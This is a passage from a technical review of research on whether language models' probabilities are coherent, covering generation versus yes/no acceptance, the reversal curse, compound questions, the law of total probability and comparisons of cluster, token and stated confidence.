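A coherence test has to compare the probability that a model gives an answer with the probability that it accepts that answer. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this. For each candidate answer, it computes the log-odds that the model writes the answer, based on the answer's first token, and the log-odds of "yes" over "no" when a second prompt asks whether the answer is right. It then measures the correlation between the two across all candidates, including those the model would rarely write.

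The models tested date from 2024. For Gemma-2-2B, the correlation was 0.76 on questions about categories, 0.58 on synonyms, 0.19 on trivia and 0.06 on guessing the last word of a passage. The trivia and last-word sets contain only correct answers, which narrows the range of values and tends to lower the correlation. The correlation also varied with the prompts, ranging from 0.54 to 0.78 on the category questions with three other pairs of prompts.

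If a question has exactly one right answer, coherence requires the two log-odds to be equal. A perfect correlation between them wouldn't guarantee this, because a model could rank the answers correctly even if its "yes" probabilities were all far too high. If a question has several right answers, the two log-odds can differ without being incoherent. For example, Gemma-2-2B outputs "yes" when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but rarely continues "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal", because "dog" is also right.

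Even then, one constraint remains. If the model gives only answers that are true in the world it takes itself to be in, it can't give an answer more often than it believes it:

P(giving the answer A) ≤ P(A is true).

Gemma-2-2B may violate this constraint for olives. Its most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of" is "fruit", but when asked whether olives are fruit, it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes". These rankings alone don't establish a violation, because "fruit" could be the most likely continuation at 0.30 while "yes" has a probability of 0.40, which the constraint allows.

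Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give a simpler comparison for a newer model, Qwen3-8B. They listed ten likely answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions using beam search, which looks for high-probability strings instead of drawing them at random. For only 592 of the questions, the answer the model was most likely to write was also the one it was most likely to accept.

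For a question with one right answer, a coherent model would rank the same answer highest both times, apart from ties. Some of the 408 mismatches may be minor, because many of the model's "yes" probabilities are close to 1 and tiny differences decide which is highest. Beam search also scores each string separately, so an answer with several common wordings can have the largest cluster without having the most likely string. Part of the mismatch might have disappeared if the study had sampled answers and grouped them by meaning. Rodriguez and colleagues did not sample or group answers either.

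### Asking about rival answers one at a time

Wang and Stengel-Eskin focus mainly on models that judge each rival answer in a separate prompt. They suggest that a model with little information about a topic tends to accept whatever claim the prompt contains, a tendency they call suggestibility. In their example, a model that doesn't know the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan might assign 60 per cent probability to his being born in 1980 and 60 per cent to his being born in 1990.

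Wang and Stengel-Eskin added up Qwen3-8B's probabilities for its own answer and for rival answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. Each probability is the rescaled token probability of "yes" when the model is asked whether an answer is correct, which they call verbalized confidence. At most one of these answers can be true, so a coherent total can't exceed 1, but many totals did. When the model's own answer was wrong, the total was often near 0, which is appropriate doubt, but a long tail of high totals made both the mean and the median larger than for questions it had answered correctly. They show the totals as distributions and give no average excess over 1.

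They concede that a total above 1 may not be strictly irrational. A person who has never heard of Kang might treat the question "Was he born in 1990?" as a hint that he was. The judgements about 1980 and 1990 would then rest on different hints, and probabilities based on different evidence needn't sum to 1. However, the hints are worthless in this procedure, because the model itself generates the rival answers and the program routinely asks about wrong ones. Anyone who reads the probability of each "yes" as the probability of that answer will still get a total above 1.

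Their remedy, **Distractor-Normalized Coherence** or DINCO, starts by dividing the model's confidence in its answer by the total. The rivals, or distractors, may overlap with each other or with the answer, so an entailment classifier gives each one two weights between 0 and 1. One weight is low if other distractors entail the claim, and the other is low if the claim doesn't contradict the original answer. With f(c) for the probability of "yes" to claim c, and c₀ for the original answer, the rescaled confidence is

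f(c₀) / β, where β = max(1, f(c₀) + Σ f(c) × uniqueness(c) × contradiction(c)), summed over the distractors.

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.85 for "Canberra", 0.60 for "Sydney", 0.60 for "Sydney, New South Wales" and 0.25 for "Melbourne". The two Sydney claims are equivalent, so each counts half. The total is 0.85 + 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.25 = 1.70, and the confidence in Canberra falls to 0.85 / 1.70 = 0.50.

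Because of the maximum with 1, the method never raises a confidence. This is sensible when the list of rivals may be incomplete, since a low total can mean that the model favours an answer missing from the list. But the method would not correct a low total when the list is complete, as with the three labels for which Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities summed to only 0.71.

Dividing by the total also assumes that suggestibility inflates every rival by the same factor, but a famous wrong answer such as Sydney might gain more than an obscure one. In Li, He and Li's data, yes/no and multiple-choice probabilities still differed after rescaling, so getting the total right is not enough.

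### What the normalization gains

DINCO's final score is the average of the rescaled confidence and the answer's cluster probability. The program estimates the cluster probability by sampling answers at temperature 1 and counting those that the entailment classifier matches to the main answer.

The table gives the calibration error of each method for the models from 2025. Wang and Stengel-Eskin sort answers into ten bins by confidence, then average the difference between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. A perfectly calibrated method scores 0. The first three models answered trivia questions from TriviaQA, and the last two answered harder factual questions from SimpleQA.

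| Model | Probability of "yes" | Cluster probability | Rescaled "yes" | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 | 0.236 | 0.171 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 | 0.233 | 0.084 | 0.177 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.300 | 0.303 | 0.218 | 0.121 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.089 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 | 0.170 | 0.105 | 0.088 |

Rescaling reduces the error for every model, so the total over rival answers is informative about overconfidence. A "yes" is weak evidence if the model would also have said "yes" to the alternatives. Averaging in the cluster probability helps further, except for Qwen3-1.7B. DINCO used five samples and five distractors, while the table's cluster probabilities come from ten samples. For Qwen3-8B, the cluster probability was less well calibrated than DINCO even when it was computed from 100 samples.

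The gains depend on handling overlaps well. Without the classifier's weights, the error of the rescaled "yes" for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.171 to 0.358, which is worse than not rescaling. The gains also depend on access to token probabilities. When DINCO instead used percentages generated by GPT-4.1, its calibration error was 0.161, still lower than that of cluster probability. But it scored a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one only 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 75.0 per cent for cluster probability.

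The study has both a cluster probability and a "yes" probability for the same answers. It averages the two and reports how well each is calibrated, but not how far apart they are. We therefore can't tell from the calibration gains how coherent the open and yes/no forms are with each other. To measure that, we would need the average difference between the two probabilities for each answer, corrected for sampling noise.

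### The original reversal curse

The third way to turn a question around is to ask for the other half of the fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They wrote 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 wordings that kept the same order. They then asked the model about each fact in both directions, using prompts that hadn't appeared in training.

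| Order in training | Accuracy in the same direction | Accuracy in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The model answered at temperature 0, so the table doesn't show how it spread probability over other answers. A second measurement partly addresses this. For facts trained with the name first, the researchers gave the model the description and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They found no detectable difference. Each description was meant to fit one person, so the two directions should have had equal probabilities, and the result is strong evidence that the model's string probabilities violate this equality. The model could easily reverse a fact when the prompt contained it.

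Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts. When asked to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, GPT-4 was right 79 per cent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent, it named the celebrity in only 33 per cent of the pairs. They asked each reverse question ten times and counted at least one right answer as a success. This is lenient, since a model that gives the right name only 5 per cent of the time would succeed on 40 per cent of the questions. But GPT-4's training to protect people's privacy may have lowered its score by making it avoid some questions about celebrities' parents.

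### When is a missing answer incoherent?

Mary Lee Pfeiffer had one son, Tom Cruise. A coherent model that names her as his mother 90 per cent of the time should name him as her son 90 per cent of the time. The two figures needn't match when a parent has several children, as Elizabeth II did. The celebrity questions include such parents. For example, *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) includes the question "Name a child of Joe Jackson".

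Suppose a model never answers "Tom Cruise" to "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?". If it names another man in 90 of 100 samples, those answers contradict its answer about Cruise's mother. If it answers "I don't know" 90 times, it may have failed to recall the name. The cluster probability of "Tom Cruise" is 0 in both cases, so the gap from 0.90 is the same.

A yes/no question better separates failed recall from incoherent credence. If the model answers "yes" to "Is Tom Cruise Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" 90 per cent of the time, it treats the fact as equally probable in both directions once the prompt supplies both names. The low cluster probability then reflects a failure of recall, and we shouldn't read it as the model's credence. If the model answers "yes" only 10 per cent of the time, its judgement depends on the direction of the question, and failed recall doesn't explain the incoherence.

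### Do both directions fit one distribution?

Seo and Lim (2026) ran the most direct recent test on probabilities in *Distilling Directional Verification*. They used parent–child facts from Wikidata, an online database, and four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, the newest being Qwen3-8B. The models rarely named a true child when asked to complete "{parent}'s child is". But when Seo and Lim scored each candidate on a list by the probability of the parent's name after "{child}'s parent is", the true child often scored highest.

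To compare the two directions fairly, we have to allow for some names being common. If both sets of probabilities come from one joint distribution, Bayes' rule gives

log P(child | parent) − log P(child) = log P(parent | child) − log P(parent).

The last term is the same for every candidate child of a given parent, so the two directions should give the same ranking of candidates once we subtract the probability of each child's name on its own.

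It does not. In the parent-to-child direction, the actor Diego Luna wrongly ranked first out of 17 candidates for the child of the actress Susana Dosamantes. Subtracting the probability of each name moved another wrong candidate, Odiseo Bichir, into first place. The child-to-parent direction correctly ranked Dosamantes's daughter, the singer Paulina Rubio, first.

Seo and Lim tested 512 parents with 64 candidate children each. When they drew the false candidates at random, the child-to-parent direction ranked a true child first for 87.9 per cent of parents. The parent-to-child direction did so for 74.6 per cent, even with a correction for name frequency tuned on other data. When the candidates had similar names, the figures were 71.3 and 57.2 per cent. The two directions must therefore have ranked different candidates first for at least 13 per cent of parents in each test.

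Part of this could be error in the correction, since nobody can compute exactly how probable a name is on its own. A more fundamental objection to calling it incoherence is that these are probabilities of how a sentence continues, and writers may use "Paulina Rubio's mother is" and "Susana Dosamantes's daughter is" in different circumstances. A perfect model of text could reproduce those habits without containing contradictory information about who is whose mother.

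Which direction works better depends on the people involved. The child-to-parent sentence was more accurate when the child had an English Wikipedia article, but the parent-to-child sentence was more accurate among 1,024 facts where only the parent had one. One explanation Seo and Lim offer is that texts usually make the better-known person the subject of the sentence.

Their scores are based on string probabilities over fixed lists of names, so they don't show how sampled answers would divide into clusters. Better reverse accuracy wouldn't show that the probabilities match in both directions either. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that some training methods improve reversal, but the models still seem to store the two directions as separate entries, whose probabilities need not match.

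### The converse in frontier models

The evidence closest to cluster probability comes from Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For example, they asked where Oasis played their first gig and, in reverse, which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. An automatic check using web search removed questions with more than one right answer, so the two directions should have roughly equal probabilities.

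Each model answered every question eight times at temperature 1, and a second model marked the answers right or wrong. The share of right answers estimates the correct answer's cluster probability, except that the researchers left out a small number of refusals and partly correct answers. They didn't group the wrong answers, but comparing the correct answer's probability across the two directions doesn't require that.

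Calderon and colleagues looked at facts that the model could reproduce when shown the original passage up to the missing name. GPT-5 could do this for nearly all of the facts. They counted a question as recalled if more than half of its marked answers were right. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of these facts when asked directly and 74 per cent when the question was reversed. Every other model except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse in reverse.

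If the right answer had the same probability in both directions, sampling noise would push some facts above 50 per cent and others below it, but equally often each way. A difference of 9 points therefore suggests that the probabilities were incoherent for at least about 9 per cent of the facts, with the correct answer's cluster more probable in the direct form than in the reverse. Wording alone doesn't seem to be responsible, because the researchers asked each question in two phrasings and none of 104 statistical tests found a significant effect of phrasing.

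The disadvantage disappeared when the models could choose from four options. Reverse questions were then easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. This is plausible, but multiple choice can make a weak belief look strong. Suppose a model gives Oasis a probability of 0.10 and each of the three wrong options 0.02, with the rest spread over bands that aren't listed. Among the four options, Oasis has a probability of 0.10 / 0.16 = 0.625, so the model will usually choose it despite its low credence. Yes/no questions would distinguish a weak belief from a failure of recall, but the benchmark has none.

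Reasoning before answering almost removed the gap. It raised GPT-5's recall by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, leaving a difference of 2 points. Larger mismatches could remain on individual facts, because a fact recalled only in the direct form and another recalled only in reverse cancel out in these totals. Comparing the two shares fact by fact would reveal these mismatches, but with eight answers per question, even a perfectly coherent model would show an average gap of up to about 0.20 from sampling noise alone.

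## Do compound questions agree with their parts?

Models rarely give a conjunction a higher probability than one of its parts, but their probabilities often violate the exact equations that relate a compound question to its parts. The best recent models come close to satisfying these equations. In a 2026 test of the law of total probability, GPT-6.1 Sol's answers missed by about 1.5 percentage points on average. Nearly all of this evidence concerns stated confidence, and the test that comes closest to measuring cluster probability has a flaw that makes its result hard to interpret.

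### Errors that grow with the number of parts

Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events. Half were about the weather in England on a random day in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold". The rest were about politics and society, such as Britain and Greece leaving the EU. The researchers asked for each probability in a separate prompt, then combined the stated numbers into expressions that equal zero for any coherent set of answers. Two of them are

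P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

Expressions like the first, which has as many positive terms as negative ones, averaged close to zero. Expressions like the second, which has one extra positive term, averaged above zero, and those with two extra positive terms were further from zero. People's judgements show the same pattern.

A pull towards 0.5 would produce it. Zhu and Griffiths explain the pull with the **Bayesian Sampler**, a psychological theory of human judgement. In this theory, a person who judges an event imagines N cases, counts those in which the event happens, and then adjusts the count as if they had also seen β extra cases with the event and β without it. If the event's underlying probability is θ, the average judgement is

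(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β).

Suppose N is 10 and β is 1. Underlying probabilities of 0.40 for A, 0.20 for "B and not A" and 0.60 for "A or B" are coherent, but the judgements are 0.417, 0.250 and 0.583, so adding the first two and subtracting the third gives 0.083 instead of zero. Each positive term beyond the number of negative terms adds β/(N + 2β), whatever the events are. The limit is 0.5 per extra term, which a model would reach by answering 0.5 to every question.

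The two errors cancel for a statement and its negation, but for three mutually exclusive answers the errors push the total above 1. This would explain the pattern seen in both Jev and people, but not Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities, which sum to less than 1.

The evidence for the Bayesian Sampler is weak. A rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the imagined cases, fits these results equally well. Zhu and Griffiths argue for the sampler by analogy, citing other researchers' argument that next-token training leads models to do something like Bayesian inference. They also found that errors were smaller in larger models, and slightly smaller at temperature 0 than at 1.

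Cluster probabilities needn't show this pattern, because a share of independent samples is an unbiased estimate of the model's probability. If the model is coherent, the expressions average zero however many terms they have. But researchers can introduce the bias by accident if they add half an answer to each count to keep the logarithmic measure finite. This adjustment is equivalent to the sampler's formula with β = 0.5. With ten samples per question, it would create an error of about 0.045 for every extra positive term.

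### Conjunctions are an easy test

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave 50 conjunctions to five models: Gemini Flash 3, Mistral Large, and Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The models stated a higher probability for the conjunction than for its part in 0 to 10 per cent of cases, depending on the model. On another 96 items, the researchers varied the strength of the evidence in steps, and the probability failed to move steadily in the expected direction, reversing in 27 to 47 per cent of cases. For the three models with full data, both rates were similar across ten languages.

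Cho and Koshiyama conclude that training has fixed one-step coherence but not coherence over several steps. That may be too strong, because the probability axioms don't determine which way evidence should move a probability. One person might think more funding makes a start-up more likely to succeed, while another thinks it makes the start-up more likely to waste the money, and both can be coherent. A four-step ladder also involves three comparisons, each of which can go wrong. If a single reversal fails an item, and each comparison independently reverses one time in ten, about 27 per cent of ladders will fail.

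The low error rate for conjunctions is weak evidence that the models are coherent, because many different pairs of probabilities satisfy the inequality. The benchmark's main test is stricter. It describes 60 situations, such as someone preparing for an exam, and asks separately for the probabilities of success and failure, which should sum to 100 per cent. Sonnet 4.6's answers summed to 92 per cent on average, even though it put a conjunction above its part in only 0.5 per cent of cases across the ten languages. Mistral Large's averaged 112 per cent, and fourteen of the sixteen models in this test averaged above 100. When the prompt stated the chance of success, every model got the sum right.

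### Fourteen questions about one stock

Andrews and Sarkar used a stricter test, which checks every constraint among a set of events at once. They showed each model a stock's last 60 daily returns, measured in standard deviations, and asked about the next day's return. Cut-offs at −1, 0 and 1 divide the possible returns into four ranges. Every combination of ranges except none or all of them is an event, which gives 2⁴ − 2 = 14 events. They asked about each event in a separate session, and the models stated probabilities to four decimal places. The sample had 100 stock-date pairs from August to December 2025.

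Incoherence varied about a hundredfold across the fifteen models. The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked was 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. Since this profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent answers, at least one of Mistral Small's probabilities typically had to move by about 20 percentage points to make its answers coherent. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, and rounding could account for no more than 0.00005.

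Accuracy varied far less than coherence, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models ranked in almost the same order on both, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This correlation may not hold outside finance, because a model can be coherent and badly wrong on questions with knowable answers. Nobody can predict the next day's return very well, so sensible forecasts all stay close to the historical frequencies, and a model that strays from them incoherently also loses accuracy.

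Andrews and Sarkar then asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks at once. Adding 16 joint events, such as stock A falling sharply while stock B rises slightly, increased the average profit by 0.0024, more than the whole of the model's baseline. Some increase was likely, because adding events can never lower the profit. They therefore also compared sets of equal size, each with four questions about one stock and four about both. In the "linked" sets, the four joint events split one of stock A's ranges according to what stock B does, so their probabilities must add up:

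P(A in range 1) = Σ P(A in range 1 and B in range j), summed over B's four ranges.

In the "dispersed" sets, each joint event involved a different range of A, so no such sum applied. Profit was 0.0010 higher for the linked sets than for the dispersed ones. In a similar comparison across two days instead of two stocks, the difference was 0.0021.

More of the incoherence already present in the model's answers is detectable with linked sets, but this doesn't mean the model reasons worse about linked events. Each question had its own session, so an answer couldn't depend on the other questions in the set, and in the two-stock comparison both kinds of set use the same 16 joint answers.

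### How the prompt changes coherence

Andrews and Sarkar also varied the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B while keeping the same 14 events.

| Change | Effect on incoherence |
|---|---|
| Show how often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count them itself and then adjust | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
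| Ask about an event and its complement together | Lower |
| Ask about two loosely related events together | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost none left |
| Average five answers to each question | Slightly lower |
| Add an irrelevant personal note | Mostly higher, up to about tenfold |

The irrelevant notes included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a remark that the writer's phone battery was at 70 per cent. The most harmful were a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent and a statement of optimism. A pull towards a fixed number could explain the effect of the gut feeling. If every answer moves a tenth of the way towards 0.70, the probabilities of four ranges will sum to 0.90 + 4 × 0.07 = 1.18 instead of 1. The Bayesian Sampler produces the same kind of error, but with a pull towards 0.50. The effect of the coffee remark is harder to explain because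 it contains no number.

Averaging helped little because 95 per cent of the answers were identical all five times, which left little randomness to remove. This model's incoherence is therefore mostly systematic, and repeated sampling won't fix it.

Asking the related questions together removed the incoherence, at least for this model and these events. *From Prompts to Posteriors* found a similar effect with questions about future events. When three models answered related questions in separate chats, their probabilities allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and constraint. When the questions were asked in a single chat, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

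Asking all the questions in a single chat has an even stronger effect on cluster probability. Suppose a model answers a whole set of linked questions in each of 100 chats and never contradicts itself within a chat. In 70 chats it names Canberra as Australia's capital and answers "yes" when asked whether the capital is Canberra. In the other 30 it names Sydney and answers "no". Each chat then describes one possible world, so the shares of each answer are averages over possible worlds and must be coherent. Such a test would show whether the model is consistent within a chat, but not whether people who each ask one of the questions get answers that fit together.

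### The year of birth of an author

The compound questions so far have joined events with "and" or "or". The law of total probability applies to questions that contain a subquestion, such as "In what year was the author of *Middlemarch* born?" Suppose a model gives these answers when asked this question in parts.

| Question | Answer | Cluster probability |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | George Eliot | 0.80 |
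| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | Charlotte Brontë | 0.20 |
| Suppose Eliot wrote it. When was the author born? | 1819 | 0.70 |
| Suppose Brontë wrote it. When was the author born? | 1819 | 0.10 |

(Eliot did write it, and 1819 is right.) The direct question should then get the answer 1819 with probability

0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.58.

If 70 per cent of the model's answers are 1819, that share is the same as it would be if the model gave Eliot a probability of 1 of having written the book. A share of 75 per cent would be incoherent whatever probability the model gave Eliot, because a weighted average of 0.70 and 0.10 can't exceed 0.70.

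"When was George Eliot born?" isn't quite the same as a conditional question that supposes Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*, because it doesn't mention the novel. If a model is uncertain about Eliot's birth year but reliably dates the novel to the 1870s, supposing that she wrote it could rule out some years. The two questions should have the same answer probabilities only if her authorship gives no information about her birth year.

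The calculation also needs to include every author to whom the model gives an appreciable probability. If names left out of the follow-up questions hold another 5 per cent, the probability from the direct question could differ by up to 0.05 for that reason. With n samples for each of the four prompts, sampling noise alone would give a perfectly coherent model with these probabilities an average gap of about 0.53/√n, which is 0.17 for ten samples and 0.05 for a hundred.

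### Total probability in frontier models

No published study appears to have run this test in full on sampled answers. Potash ran it on the stated confidence of seven current models, using problems like the one about a news source that may be careful or careless. He measures the gap in log-odds between the direct answer and the weighted average. In the *Middlemarch* example, a direct answer of 0.70 and a weighted average of 0.58 differ by 0.52 in log-odds. Near even odds, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

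He worded some of the problems in three ways. A gap that changes sign with the wording is probably noise, while one that keeps the same sign is a real inconsistency in the judgements. The last column shows the estimated gap after subtracting the noise.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
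| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

The persistent gap is a root mean square, so a few large errors can push it above the average gap, as they do for DeepSeek. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap. GLM's seems to be mostly noise, which averaging over several wordings would reduce, but Gemini's would remain. The intervals are wide because each model had only 83 tests.

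All seven models were nearly coherent when a problem with a single unknown stated every number, since this only requires a calculation. The gaps were largest for conjunctions of linked claims with evidence in words such as "usually", averaging 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. The same two models had gaps of about 0.1 on fault-diagnosis problems that were just as vague but had no conjunction, so vague wording wasn't the main difficulty. Haiku and DeepSeek tended to give the compound claim a higher probability than their answers about the parts implied, and Gemini gave it a lower one. The 2023 models in Zhu and Griffiths' test all erred in the same direction, but these models don't, so a single human-like bias no longer describes the errors well.

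A large gap is a useful sign of error. The problems have exact solutions, so Potash could check the answers, and each model's average error was two to five times as large where the gap exceeded 0.5 as where it was below 0.1. But the gap doesn't show which number is closer to the truth. The weighted average was closer than the direct answer in only 39 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the model, so splitting a question into parts is not a reliable way to improve the answer.

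In these problems, the prompt contains all the evidence. A model that instead has to recall that Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* may fail to do so when the question doesn't ask for her name.

### Right about both parts, wrong about the whole

Research on questions that need two remembered facts has mostly measured accuracy. Press and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-3 models often failed such questions even when they could answer both parts. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines this **compositionality gap** as the share of examples in which a model answers both parts correctly but the full question incorrectly. It also finds the gap in newer models, on tasks such as finding the birth year of a book's author.

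This kind of gap doesn't establish incoherence. If we draw one answer to each question from the coherent *Middlemarch* model, both parts will be right 56 per cent of the time. The answer to the whole question will still be wrong in 42 per cent of those cases, because the model gives the correct answer, 1819, a probability of only 0.58.

Taking the most probable answer to each question doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.60 to Eliot and 0.40 to Brontë. Given Eliot, it assigns 0.60 to 1819 and spreads the rest over various other years. Given Brontë, it assigns 1.00 to 1816. Its top answers to both parts are right, but if the model is coherent, 1819 gets 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 on the whole question and 1816 gets 0.40, so its top answer there is wrong.

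The gap is much better evidence when the model is nearly certain of both parts. If each part has a probability of at least 0.95, the whole must have at least 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90. Studies of the gap therefore need to measure how stable the answers to the parts are. *Composition Collapse* (2026) similarly criticizes the usual score for mixing unreliable knowledge of the parts with a failure to combine them. It first checks that a model gives each fact consistently across paraphrases.

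*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports failure rates of up to 18 per cent on two-step questions whose parts the model had answered correctly. Without the probabilities of the parts, we can't tell how many of these failures a coherent model would also make. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) gives stronger evidence of incoherence. It trained models on invented facts about 100,000 people and asked questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?". Accuracy reached 97 per cent in the best versions, yet in most versions a model that had learned both the friend and the friend's birthday could rarely combine them. If the 97 per cent reflects answers given with near certainty, as seems likely for facts learned so thoroughly, the models' cluster probabilities must have violated the law of total probability by a wide margin.

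One reason may be that the model never uses the intermediate answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies of models' internal workings in which the model retrieved the linking name, the equivalent of "Eliot", but its later layers often didn't use it. This should matter less for a model that reasons before it answers, because it can write down the name and then use it to recall the birth year.

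Matta and colleagues come closest to testing cluster probability. They applied the product rule to two-step questions and found an average deviation of 0.257 for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model. Some of that is sampling noise. With 16 samples per question and probabilities like those in the *Middlemarch* example, even a coherent model would show a deviation of about 0.13.

A more serious problem is that the test uses the share of the most common answer, right or wrong, for the full question, but the share of the correct answer for the first step. Suppose a model is certain that Brontë wrote *Middlemarch* and that she was born in 1816. It always answers the full question with 1816, so its confidence there is 1. Its confidence in Eliot is 0, so the product is 0, and the test records the largest possible deviation for a model that is wrong but perfectly coherent. Following up every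 first-step answer and tracking one fixed final answer would avoid this.

### Several questions about one claim

Farquhar and colleagues also ask several questions about one fact in their version of semantic entropy for long texts. A language model splits a passage, such as a biography, into factual claims. For each claim, it writes several questions that the claim would answer. The model that wrote the passage then answers each question several times. For each question, the program adds the claim to these answers, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy. The claim's score is the average entropy across its questions, and a high score suggests that the model made the claim up.

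This procedure collects linked questions and sampled clusters, which is most of what a coherence test needs, but averaging the entropies discards the information about whether the answers agree. Suppose the claim is that George Eliot was born in 1819, and all three of the model's new answers to one question contradict it. If the three answers name the same other year, the clusters, counting the original claim, have sizes 3 and 1, and the entropy is 0.56. If they name three different years, the entropy is 1.39. The consistent contradiction gets the lower uncertainty score, although it is a clearer sign that the model's answers depend on how one asks.

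The score can also be high for a coherent model. "Which novelist was born in 1819?" is a natural question for this claim, but Herman Melville was also born that year. A model that had learned both birth years might divide its answers between the two novelists. The results therefore don't test total probability, although none of this is a defect in a method for catching errors. A test of total probability would have to keep the cluster probabilities for each question and add the conditional questions that connect them.

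### When a model sees its own answers

A different test of total probability replaces the subquestion with the model's own previous answer. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with A or B, each with probability 0.50, and we then ask it to answer again with the first answer still in its context. It now gives A a probability of 0.80 if its first answer was A and 0.30 if it was B. The expected probability of A on the second answer is therefore 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.55. This should equal the initial 0.50, a condition statisticians call the martingale property, so the model is incoherent by 0.05.

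Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, calculate how much money a model could lose because of such a gap. A bookie can trade with the model both before and after it updates. If the two distributions differ by D (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), the most the bookie can be sure of winning is D/(1 + D) of the model's starting money. For a gap of 0.05, that is just under 5 per cent.

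Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the property in *From Drift to Coherence* by asking Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B to write a long series of answers to the same multiple-choice question, one letter per line. They recorded the token probability of each letter at every step. Since the letter is the whole answer, this is close to a cluster probability. For Llama, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Drift was much smaller when the prompt began with a few answers the model had given independently to the ordinary question.

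Kim and colleagues suggest that the series gradually brings out a coherent belief that the model can't access immediately. Their accuracy figures make this doubtful. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama was right 78 per cent of the time when asked directly, but only 50 per cent of the time when they took its answer from the long series. Starting the series with five independent answers brought accuracy back to 78 per cent. Asking for a series seems to have changed the model's answers, and the probabilities then settled at less accurate values. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that a flat average is a weaker condition than the martingale property. The probability of A can drift up after some histories and down after others while the average stays flat.

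Reason and colleagues stress that this kind of coherence holds for only one prediction and one kind of new information at a time. A model whose next answer follows properly from its last might still give 1819 a probability of 0.58 when asked in parts for the birth year of the author of *Middlemarch*, and 0.30 when asked directly.

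## Is cluster probability more coherent than token probability or stated confidence?

No published study shows that cluster probability is more coherent than token probability or stated confidence. Only one study appears to have tested all three against constraints that link different questions. In that study, cluster probability violated the product rule for two-step questions about as badly as token probability did. Stated confidence violated it much less, but mainly because it was near 100% for almost everything.

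### One model, three readouts

Matta and colleagues tested Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model from 2025. To get its stated confidence, they had it answer a question, then asked in the same conversation how likely the answer was to be correct. To get a token probability, they showed it a question with a proposed answer, asked for "True" or "False", and rescaled the probabilities of the two words to sum to 1. Cluster probability is the only one of the three estimators based on how often sampled answers agree. They computed it with SliCK, which draws 16 answers, has a judge model group them by meaning, and uses each group's share of the answers as its probability.

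They define three structural metrics. **Normalization** measures how far the model's total confidence across all its different answers to one question is from 1. The other two are their tests on two-step questions. **Conjunction consistency** measures the deviation from the product rule. **Entailment monotonicity** requires that, when the prompt supplies the correct first step, confidence in the second step be at least as high as confidence in the full question.

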